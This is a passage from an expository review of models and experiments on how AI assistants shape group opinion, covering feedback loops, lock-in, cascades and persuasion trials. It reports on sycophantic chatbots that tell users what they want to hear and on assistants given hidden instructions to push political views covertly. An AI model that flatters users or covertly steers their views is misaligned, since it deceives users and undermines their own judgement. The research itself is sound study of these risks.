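In most cases, the AI brings the weight closer to 67%. But if the minority relies heavily on the AI and the majority hardly uses it, fast retraining makes the consensus worse than it would be with no AI. The minority mostly hears answers dominated by the majority, and the minority's information reaches the majority less and less. With slow retraining, the same AI still improves on the 76%.

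A developer would not know exactly how segregated the population is or who relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights improve the consensus for every level of segregation in a given range and every pattern of reliance. They prove that practically no weights do this below a certain value of ρ, but a range of weights does above it. Fast retraining feeds the network's current distortions back into the AI's answer, and the effect on the consensus depends on details the developer cannot see. With slow retraining, the answer stays close to the AI's first sample of opinions, taken before people had influenced one another.

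Slow retraining looks good in this model partly because no new information ever arrives. In a changing world, an assistant that updated slowly would repeat outdated answers. The theorem therefore supports the claim that feedback is hazardous more strongly than the claim that developers should retrain rarely.

The choice of training data matters at any speed. If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse, and the effect grows with segregation. Favouring the minority doesn't reliably correct this, and when reliance is low, it helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

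Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with two local ones. This version of the model has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. Each local AI learns about one topic from the group with first-hand information about it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. Local AIs always improve learning compared with having no AI, and replacing them with a global AI worsens learning about at least one topic.

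In the example with a two-to-one majority and no AI, the informed group's knowledge keeps 76% of its proper weight on the majority's topic and 24% on the minority's topic. A global AI with one set of training weights can only raise one figure by lowering the other, since the two always add up to 100%. If each group instead gives 30% of its weight to the local AI for its own topic and 10% to the other local AI, with ρ = 0.5, the figures rise to 88% and 56%.

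Much of this advantage comes from how the model represents ignorance. People who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, and the global AI averages these zeros in as if they were information. It must also give each group the same training weight on both topics. A single assistant could avoid the second restriction by giving more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on soil, so the result supports training on informed sources more than it supports having many assistants.

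### A chatbot that agrees with each user

A sycophantic chatbot, which tells users what they want to hear, does not push all users toward the same opinion. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the user expresses a view and the chatbot chooses whatever evidence will most increase the user's belief in it. Two users who lean opposite ways therefore receive opposite encouragement.

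*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) describes one such user with an equation for H, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives a claim. H is zero when the user is undecided. In the symmetrical case,

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H),

where a is the strength of the feedback between user and chatbot, and r is the user's tendency to return to neutral. If a is below 2r, the user drifts back to being undecided. Above 2r, being undecided is unstable, and the user settles on one side or the other depending on their prior belief. With a = 3 and r = 1, users who started slightly in favour end up 83% confident that the claim is true, and those who started slightly against end up 83% confident that it is false. Everyone has used the same chatbot, and the population has split.

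In Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), *Teacher Knows It Best*, users also feel a pull of strength J towards each of their contacts. According to the equations, two linked users with the same a and r who have settled on opposite sides can continue to disagree if J is below about 0.34. Above that, the slightest disturbance eventually brings them to the same side. An assistant that agrees with everyone therefore does not necessarily unify its users, but their influence on each other still might.

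The paper's simulation is only partly a contrary case. On a scale-free network of 1,000 people, everyone kept the same wrong belief unless some of the best-connected people moved steadily towards the truth and drew the others after them. But the simulated users all started close to neutral, and the listed settings favour the wrong belief. With those settings, each user's belief has only one resting point in the equation, on the wrong side, so the users would have ended up agreeing even without any contacts.

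In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions with a chatbot, using language models to play the people. They varied whether the chatbot was told to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and how much information it had about the user. A neutral chatbot had more effect in groups of similar people than in mixed groups, perhaps because similar people would otherwise have reinforced one another's views. Having the user's profile increased the chatbot's influence when it agreed or disagreed. Grisold and Schneider present these results as hypotheses, which is appropriate because no humans took part.

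### How to tell averaging from thresholds

Yes-or-no data can make averaging look like a cascade. In the evenly mixed population, both camps end below 0.5 without the AI, and one ends above 0.5 with it. Ratings would show everyone moving by 0.13, but a vote would show support jumping from zero to half. The experiment by Lazzaro and colleagues has the same limitation. Most participants switched from declining to adopting at a particular number of peers, which would also happen if each additional peer made the product slightly more attractive.

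A more informative test would collect ratings from the same people as more of their contacts disagree with them. Averaging predicts that each additional contact moves a person's rating a little, while a threshold model predicts no change until a sudden large one. The ratings have to come from the same people throughout because the average rating of a group can also change smoothly when its members have different thresholds.

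In the dense network described earlier, raising the number of initial adopters from 5,000 to 7,000 tipped almost everyone in a population of a million. Under DeGroot's rule, moving 5,000 random people from 0 to 1, and then letting them update like everyone else, would raise the final opinion by about 0.005 on average. Moving 7,000 would raise it by about 0.007.

The models also predict different outcomes if an assistant stops taking sides. In the Friedkin–Johnsen example, the shift of 0.13 shrinks by 30% per round once the AI stops editing, so about half of it is gone after two rounds. In a threshold model with permanent adoption, everyone who adopted the view keeps it. A quick return to earlier opinions would therefore be evidence for averaging with stubbornness. A lasting change would be harder to interpret, since DeGroot's rule without stubbornness also predicts one.

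Two equally influential assistants with opposing views would also help distinguish the models. The averaging model predicts that they pull people towards the midpoint between their views. The threshold model, with a threshold of 0.18 as in the earlier example of rival assistants, predicts that they make the new view easier to adopt.

Averaging keeps every opinion within the range of the starting opinions and the assistant's own, and threshold models have no degrees of opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. If users who already held the most extreme views in their network became more extreme still, a feedback model like that of Ghosh and colleagues would describe this better than either averaging or thresholds.

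## Lock-in models: how a shared answer becomes hard to reverse

Threshold models assume that people keep a view once they adopt it, and lock-in models offer possible explanations for this. An option may become more attractive as more people adopt it, people may stop revealing what they privately know, or the assistant and its users may keep confirming each other's beliefs.

### When each adopter adds to the appeal

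On an island that has just imported its first cars, drivers don't care which side of the road they use as long as everyone else uses the same one. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. Arthur used this example in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) to introduce a model of what economists call increasing returns. He published the best-known version of the model in 1989.

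Two technologies, A and B, compete for newcomers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the newcomers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A newcomer values a technology at a fixed amount plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. Each person chooses once and keeps that choice.

Suppose each newcomer values their favourite of two assistants, A and B, 10 points above the other, and every existing user adds 0.3 points to an assistant's value. Once A leads by 34 users, every later newcomer chooses A, even those who prefer B, because 34 × 0.3 is 10.2. Until one assistant has that lead, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one at random. In Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns, the lead is a random walk between two absorbing barriers, and it must eventually reach one of them. Here that takes 1,156 arrivals on average (34²), and each assistant is equally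 likely to win. If A gets 17 users ahead, its chance of winning rises to 75%.

The result becomes harder to reverse as more people arrive. At a lead of 34, a discount worth slightly more than 0.2 points would win back the newcomers who prefer B, but at a lead of 1,034 it would take one worth more than 300 points. Arthur also showed that the winner is not necessarily the better technology, and that an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict which one would win. If popularity made a technology less attractive, the two would end up with equal shares.

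It is unclear how well lock-in models describe assistants. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, a technology with a network of users can lock in much of its market once it gets ahead. Assistants might benefit from usage data or from tools that other companies build for them. But people can consult several assistants and switch between them, which the adopters in Arthur's model cannot do. Lock-in seems more plausible where switching is hard, for example because an employer has built its systems around one assistant.

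Even then, users are locked in to the source, and its answers can still change. An opinion would lock in this way only if agreement itself were valuable, as it is for drivers choosing a side of the road. A factual claim does not become more accurate when more people believe it, although rejecting it may become socially harder.

### Reliance that sustains itself

People may also keep using an assistant because support from other people has deteriorated. *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* (Wang, 2026) models a population that turns to AI for advice and emotional support. Each person is a casual user, a dependent user or someone who relies mainly on other humans. A variable called relational capital, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how available and trusted human support is. AI use erodes it, and contact between people rebuilds it. When it is low, more people start using AI and fewer dependent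 users stop.

Wang's invasion number is the average number of new users whom one casual user brings in, including those brought in after that user becomes dependent. With the values in Wang's main example, it is 0.85 when human support is intact, so a small amount of AI reliance dies out. Without human support, it would be 13.4. A large enough shock therefore moves the population into a second stable state, in which 48% of people are dependent, 26% are casual users and relational capital is only 0.29.

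Reversing high reliance on AI takes more than undoing the change that caused it. Suppose the pressure to start using AI rises until the invasion number passes 1 and reliance takes over. Reducing the number to 0.9 would not return the population to low reliance, because the high-reliance state exists whenever the number is above about 0.69.

Links between groups can also start the process. Wang simulated 30 groups in two communities, where people were influenced by AI users in other groups as well as their own. The influence between groups raised the invasion number for the whole network from 0.85 to 1.13, so a small start that would have died out in any isolated group spread to all of them.

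Wang chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the trap is still a hypothesis for real populations. Wang's model also covers reliance, not opinions. In the threshold model of a shared assistant, greater reliance would correspond to the assistant having a larger share of influence.

### When decisions stop revealing what people know

A shared answer can also persist because people who go along with it don't reveal the information that would have ended the agreement. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which people do best to follow earlier decisions regardless of their own information. Unlike a global cascade in Watts's model, it requires no threshold or pressure to conform.

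Suppose people decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and each sees all earlier decisions but not the impressions behind them. The first person follows their own impression. The second can infer that impression from the first person's decision, and flips a coin if their own impression points the other way. If both accept, the third person accepts too, even with a contrary impression, because the evidence from two acceptances outweighs it. The third decision therefore reveals nothing about that person's impression, so the fourth person and everyone after them face the same choice as the third.

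After two people, there is a 60% chance that a correct cascade has begun and a 19% chance that a wrong one has. Otherwise the two decisions cancel out and the process starts again. The queue eventually settles on the right answer 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%. A majority vote among 101 people with the same private impressions would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The queue does much worse because its decisions reflect the impressions of only the first few people, however long it becomes.

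Informational cascades are fragile because later followers add no evidence, however many there are. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast them with conformity based on sanctions or increasing returns, which becomes more robust as more people join. A public signal slightly weaker than one person's private impression is enough to make people consult their own impressions again.

They cite a possible case from a village in New Mexico, where the share of 84 growers planting a high-yielding hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was 3%, because the villagers decided that the corn tasted worse. The case fits the model only loosely, since the growers could learn from their own harvests as well as from their neighbours' choices.

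Repeated public information makes a correct cascade more likely. When private impressions are 75% accurate, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per 1,000 people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. But a weak public signal before anyone has decided, such as the opinion of an assistant that everyone consults first, can leave some people worse off because it makes early decisions less informative.

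### The same AI signal for everyone

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, by Lu and colleagues, adds such a signal to the queue. Before judging whether a news story is true, every user sees the same AI verdict and earlier users' judgements. Users give a source that is right with probability q a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), which is about 0.85 if q is 70% and 1.73 if q is 85%.

If the AI is at least as accurate as users' own impressions, the first user adopts its answer. The second user learns nothing new from that judgement and so is in the same position, and everyone follows the AI whether it is right or wrong.

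If the AI is less accurate than that, users can still correct it. Suppose their impressions are 70% accurate and the AI wrongly calls a false story true:

1. There is a 30% chance that the first user's impression agrees with the AI. The user then accepts the story, and everyone else follows.
2. Otherwise the first user rejects it. There is a 70% chance that the second user's impression also points to false, in which case that user and everyone afterwards reject the story.
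3. If the second user's impression points to true instead, the user accepts the story. The two judgements cancel out, and the third user is in the same position as the first.

The probability w that the wrong verdict prevails is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × w, which gives w = 0.3/0.79, or 38%. The AI's wrong verdict needs a lead of only one judgement to prevail, while the correct one needs a lead of two. The result does not depend on exactly how accurate the AI is. An AI that is right 51% of the time is as hard to correct when it is wrong as one that is right 69% of the time, although it makes more mistakes.

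The same calculation gives an 89% chance that a correct verdict prevails. Lu and colleagues call these two abilities preservation and correction. They show that making a single shared AI more accurate cannot improve both.

| AI accuracy | Correct AI verdict prevails | Wrong AI verdict is corrected | Final judgement is right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89% | 62% | 78% |
| 69% | 89% | 62% | 80% |
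| 70% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 85% | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| 95% | 100% | 0% | 95% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 69% to 70% makes the group's final judgement worse, because users stop contributing their own information. Following the AI from the start is better than treating it as weak evidence only if the AI is at least about 84.5% accurate. If letting an AI error spread is five times as harmful as overturning a correct verdict, the required accuracy rises to 96%.

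In practice, users act on how accurate they believe the AI is. Suppose an AI is right only 55% of the time. If users recognise that it is weaker than their own impressions, the group is right about 77% of the time. If they think it is stronger, they all follow it and the group is right 55% of the time, worse than the 75% they would achieve with no AI. Underestimating a strong AI is less harmful, because the group is still right up to 89% of the time. The sharp jump at 70% also depends on everyone weighing evidence the same way. In experimental data that Lu and colleagues analysed, participants varied widely, and on average gave the AI less weight than their own impression.

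### Giving users different signals

A wrong verdict is hard to correct because users share the same error. If each user receives a separate AI verdict, good advice to one user can offset bad advice to the previous one, and later users can again learn something new from their judgements.

Lu and colleagues simulated groups of 60 users in which 60% gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. With an AI that was 85% accurate, giving each user an independent verdict raised the share of groups that reached the right answer from 85% to 99%. With an AI that was 60% accurate, the share rose from 77% to 88%.

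Those gains depend on the verdicts having independent errors, which is hard to achieve. Asking the same assistant again, or a rival trained on much of the same text, may well produce the same mistake, and different wording would not help. The simulations therefore support using independent sources more strongly than they support using more brands of assistant.

Lu and colleagues also tested sending a story to an expert when users were slow to agree, since users take longer to agree when the AI is wrong, whether they accept its verdict or overturn it. But the difference is small: in their model, with impressions that are 70% accurate, users agree after an average of 2.2 judgements when a weak AI is wrong and 1.6 when it is right. If users follow the AI immediately, there is no delay to detect, so the method fails where uncorrected errors are most likely.

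### A loop of mutual trust

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models an AI that learns from its users, unlike the AI in the models of hidden information, which gives its verdict once and does not learn from them. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, the AI and every user make a new, noisy measurement. The AI also sees what each user believes, and each user sees what the AI believes, but users never communicate with one another.

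Beliefs have both a value and a confidence, measured as precision (one divided by the variance). The AI counts each user's confidence at a fraction λ₁ of its face value, and users count the AI's at a fraction λ₂. If p is the confidence that comes from someone's own measurements, u a user's total confidence and v the AI's, then

u(t+1) = p(t+1) + λ₂ v(t),

v(t+1) = p(t+1) + (N − 1) λ₁ u(t).

If every user gains one unit of confidence from a measurement, the AI adds up the users' contributions and gets (N − 1)λ₁. It reports this total back, and each user adds λ₂ times that amount to their own confidence. After two rounds, the original unit has returned to each user as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units, which users treat as new evidence and pass on again.

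If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, so confidence grows in proportion to the number of measurements and beliefs approach the truth. Above 1, the echoes get stronger and confidence grows exponentially. New measurements still arrive at a constant rate, so they soon have almost no effect on beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs then have zero probability of converging to the truth.

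With N = 101, the condition is 100λ₁λ₂ > 1. If the AI and the users each count the other's confidence at 9% of its face value, 100λ₁λ₂ is 0.81 and the echo fades. At 11%, it is 1.21, so the echo grows by 21% every two rounds. After 100 rounds, the echo is almost 14,000 times its starting strength.

"Zero probability of converging to the truth" rules out only an exactly correct answer. At 11%, the equations imply that the final belief depends mainly on roughly the first 20 rounds, but it combines all 100 users' measurements from those rounds, so it would typically be off by only about 2 or 3% of the error in a single measurement. The more serious problem is that the group can no longer learn. If the quantity changed after 100 rounds, the new measurements would hardly affect anyone's belief. A bias that all the early measurements shared would also persist.

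### Two conditions for the loop

The first condition is that users unknowingly count their own views twice. Each user treats the AI as an independent source, although its belief already includes theirs. The double counting would disappear if, before each update, users and the AI removed what they had already told each other. Real users can hardly do this, because they cannot see how much of an assistant's answer came from people like them. But they may give less weight to an answer that only repeats their own view, which would lower λ₂.

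The other condition is that the AI's trust in each user doesn't fall as the number of users grows. For a million users, the formula requires only that λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.001, so nearly any widely used assistant would cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues caution against this reading, noting that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, so a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

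Suppose the AI's trust in each user shrinks in proportion to the number of users, so that λ₁ = c/(N − 1), where c is its total trust in all users. The condition for lock-in becomes cλ₂ > 1, which doesn't depend on population size. If c is 1, the AI counts all its users together as one average user, and lock-in would require users to trust it more than they trust themselves. If c is 10, λ₂ only has to exceed 0.1.

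The realistic value depends on how training turns many people's opinions into confidence, which the model leaves out. An AI should be more confident after a thousand independent reports than after one, but not after a thousand repetitions of its own earlier answer, so the danger comes from training that cannot distinguish the two. How often the AI is retrained also matters, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

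Qiu and colleagues show that when trust varies from user to user, the relevant quantity is the sum over all users of the AI's trust in the user times the user's trust in the AI, provided that trust changes slowly. If the AI's trust in each of 100 users is 0.11, ten users who trust it fully are enough to bring the sum to 1.1. The AI eventually sways the other 90 too, unless they ignore it completely, because its confidence grows without limit and outweighs any fixed discount they apply to it.

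### A simulation with language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents began with opinions on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round they consulted an authority, played by the same model, which drew its view from the agents' opinions. GPT-4.1 then rated each agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

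On all four topics, the range of opinions narrowed and the group settled near 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly all were close to 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

This shows that a feedback loop can produce agreement among language models, but it provides little evidence about how extreme people would become. The instructions told agents that the authority had expertise, barred them from calling the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance, all of which may have pushed them towards one end of the scale. Because one model played every part, its leanings could also have moved all the agents in the same direction.

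The agents received no new evidence either, so the simulation did not test the formal model's main prediction, that later evidence stops mattering. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations should include new evidence. They also looked for declining diversity in real chat logs, with mixed results.

### Links, records and corrections

None of these mechanisms necessarily requires users to know one another.

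| Mechanism | What connects users | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | The total number of adopters, or the adopters among a person's contacts | An incentive larger than the leader's advantage, or a coordinated switch |
| Informational cascade | A visible record of earlier decisions | New public evidence |
| Loop of mutual trust | Only the assistant | Separating users' new evidence from the assistant's earlier answers |

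In Arthur's model, only the total number of adopters matters. If the benefit comes from particular people adopting, it also matters who is connected to whom. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the example of a railway track gauge, which becomes more valuable as more connecting railways use it. If colleagues similarly benefit from using the same assistant, different workplaces could settle on different assistants.

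Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a public tally of earlier choices can replace the full history in an informational cascade. In their basic model, people need to know only how many more have accepted an option than rejected it. Ratings and comments provide such a record, unlike private conversations with an assistant.

If users had no record of each other's judgements, those who trust the assistant less than their own impressions would follow their impressions. If 70% of those impressions were right, the majority of a large population would be right too. Users who trust the assistant more would all follow it, so their agreement would come from common exposure to it.

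A visible record of earlier judgements can make that agreement much harder to undo. Suppose an assistant that is 85% accurate withdraws a wrong answer and gives the correct one. Users who understand that the earlier judgements merely repeated the old answer would ignore them and accept the correction. But users who mistake them for independent opinions would give each the weight of a private impression, 0.85. Four such judgements total 3.4, while the correction (1.73) and a user's own impression in its favour (0.85) total only 2.6, so the user would keep the mistaken view and add a fifth judgement to the record.

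## Experiments on individuals: how much weight users give an assistant

The models described so far assume a value for the assistant's weight, either as a number of contacts (w) or as a share of all influence (s). Few experiments measure either directly. Most measure how far opinions move after a conversation with an AI, and converting that shift into a weight requires further assumptions.

### The AI, one's own impression and other people's

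*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, by Lu and colleagues, gives the most direct estimate by reanalysing an experiment with 480 sequences of 11 people. Each participant read a news story, judged whether it was real or fake, saw the judgements of people earlier in the sequence, and then gave a final judgement. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, participants saw an AI's verdict before forming their first impression, and in the rest they saw it afterwards.

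When the AI's verdict came afterwards, it counted about half as much as a participant's own impression (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67) and as much as about 3.5 earlier judgements. When it came first, it counted as much as 6.1 earlier judgements. People who ask an assistant before thinking about a question may therefore give its answer more weight.

By the standards of the Bayesian model behind the estimate, participants trusted their own impressions far too much. The AI was right 75% of the time, while their impressions were right about 51.5% of the time. Someone who knew both figures would have given the AI's verdict the same weight as 18 such impressions.

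People also varied widely around this average. About 46% gave their own impression clearly more weight than the AI. Another 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, enough to follow it outright if nobody else had judged the story yet. The remaining 34% did not fit clearly into either group. In the sequences without an AI, Lu and colleagues found no comparable group that would follow a single earlier judgement. In a threshold model, the 20% who follow the AI would belong to the seed.

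If earlier judgements stand in for contacts, w is 3.5, and at a threshold of 0.18 the assistant alone would convert everyone with up to 15 contacts. This value of w is probably too high for political opinions. The earlier judgements came from strangers, whom participants had no reason to trust or please. Disagreeing with friends about politics can damage the friendship, and people usually know which friends are well informed. A political opinion is also likely to be firmer than a first guess about a headline, and Watts's rule has no separate term for what a person already thinks. The estimate also rests on one experiment with 40 news stories.

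### Conversations designed to persuade

Much larger trials have tested AI models instructed to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points relative to a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed.

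Two of the findings apply to an assistant that gives everyone the same answer. Tailoring the argument to the user added less than half a point, so a uniform argument is almost as persuasive. Participants who only read a 200-word AI-written message still moved by about 7 points, roughly two thirds as much as those who had a conversation.

Preferences between candidates can be harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Afterwards, the two groups' preferences differed by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced gaps of about 10 points. Because the groups were pushed in opposite directions, a single chatbot's effect was perhaps half the gap. When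 the researchers told the chatbots in the Canadian experiment to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by more than half. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the results apply to real campaigns (Nature Asia, 2025).

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to compare AI with human persuaders. The AI moved opinion by about 13 points on average, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters. If the effects of conversations add up, one with the AI had about the same effect as nearly three with an ordinary stranger. This ratio is close to the 3.5 from the news experiment, but it again compares the AI with strangers rather than friends. The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to replies of about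 50 words at human writing speed.

The persuasion trials also give a rough value for s, the assistant's share of influence. In an averaging model, s is the fraction of the distance to the assistant's position that a user moves in one step. If a typical participant started at 50 and the AI argued for 100, a shift of 9.4 points would give a share of 0.19. In the threshold model with φ = 0.18, a lasting share of that size would convert every user through common exposure alone.

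### How quickly the effect fades

The shift shrinks over time. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained after more than a month. That estimate relies on the correlation between each participant's immediate and later changes. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups gives an estimate of 26%, but it is too imprecise to rule out zero.

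The 2026 comparison with human persuaders has the longest follow-up. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By the same rough conversion, 1.9 points corresponds to a share of about 0.04. That is far too little to convert everyone directly, but a similar share considerably widened the cascade window in the threshold model of a shared assistant.

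An averaging model with stubbornness predicts this kind of fading after the AI stops arguing. The fading does not fit well with Watts's assumption that adoption is permanent. But an assistant in regular use could repeat its argument before the effect of the last conversation had gone, so measuring the effect of a single conversation may understate the assistant's lasting influence.

### Slanted answers and suggested sentences

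People who consult an assistant usually want information, not a debate. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this situation by having 299 American Democrats and Republicans use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to learn about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage. Some participants had a version with hidden instructions to take a liberal or conservative position. About 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

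The slant still affected participants' opinions. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version roughly quadrupled the odds of a larger conservative shift in both parties, compared with the neutral version. The neutral version also moved both parties towards the liberal position on those topics, so a model may shift opinions even without hidden instructions. Participants had little reason to hold firm views on these topics, though, and the effect may be weaker on familiar ones.

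In a second task, participants divided a city budget and then discussed it with the model. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. In this task, 48% of participants asked for the model's opinion, so it was less like looking something up. The effect was not smaller in either task among participants who recognised the bias.

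A writing assistant can influence people even if they don't ask it anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text arguing for one side. The suggestions changed the opinions in the posts, as rated by independent judges, and the writers' answers to a later survey.

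Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with biased autocomplete suggestions on subjects such as the death penalty. The abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* describes two experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* gives the shift as roughly 0.5 points on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments did, and warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift.

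One possible reason is that suggestions change how people write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a shift from recalling one's own ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. Writing assistants also combine the two routes to uniform opinion unusually closely, because a suggestion that influences the writer can also end up in a post that the writer's contacts read.

### Eight weeks of everyday use

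In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose it themselves. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI. A third group received neither form of persuasion.

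| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

Part of the reason is that users rarely saw the hidden argument, since the assistant raised UBI in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Adjusting for this doubles the effect, but only to 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 when the assistant argued openly.

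If a typical user started in the middle of the five-point scale, a shift of 0.05 would correspond to a share of influence of about 0.025. In a threshold model with φ = 0.18, this would raise the largest number of contacts a person can have and still be vulnerable from five to six, and the upper edge of the cascade window from an average of 5.8 contacts to about 7.5. An effect that looks negligible in a survey could therefore matter in a network close to that edge, but the same share would make almost no difference if people's thresholds were near one half.

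Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the hidden campaign on UBI, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. This result is probably a better guide than the hidden campaign to what happens when a user raises a subject and the answer leans one way. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is closer still to ordinary advice because its chatbot had no assigned side, but it measured how far users with opposing views moved towards each other, not how far all users moved in one direction.

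On the researchers' platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year on these broader subjects. But a politically engaged minority probably has most of these conversations, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

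### Average shifts and changes of side

A threshold model requires the number of people who change sides, which can't be calculated from the average shift alone. Suppose a conversation raises everyone's support by 13 points on a scale of 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as in favour. If 100 opponents all start at 40, they all end up in favour, but if they all start at 20, they are all still opposed.

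In the comparison with human persuaders, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Some of the 48% would have switched anyway, because people near the midpoint can give different answers to the same question even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The researchers also measured these changes immediately after the conversation. If the average shift later fell to 14% of its original size, many of those who switched may well have changed back.

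Voting intentions changed much less. Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and, when the chatbot could use facts, 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The change on UBI was 21 points, but few Americans have settled views about the policy, and the calculation treated a neutral answer as opposition, so a supporter who became undecided counted as having changed sides.

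Even an exact count of these changes would not show how much an assistant lowers a person's threshold, because that requires varying both the assistant's answer and the number of contacts who have adopted the opinion. Lu and colleagues had such data, but only for strangers' judgements of news. Lazzaro and colleagues' lottery experiment could be repeated with half of the participants also receiving an assistant's recommendation, which would show how many peers have the same influence as the recommendation. If the experiment used real friends and a contested opinion instead of a lottery, the result would be close to the w that the threshold model needs.

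### Rival sources, repetition and telling others

In most of the trials, one AI made its case and nobody argued against it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a mild form of opposition. ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans, each about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. A friend or rival assistant who argued the opposite case might reduce it more. Lin and colleagues used chatbots on opposite sides, but each participant spoke to only one of them.

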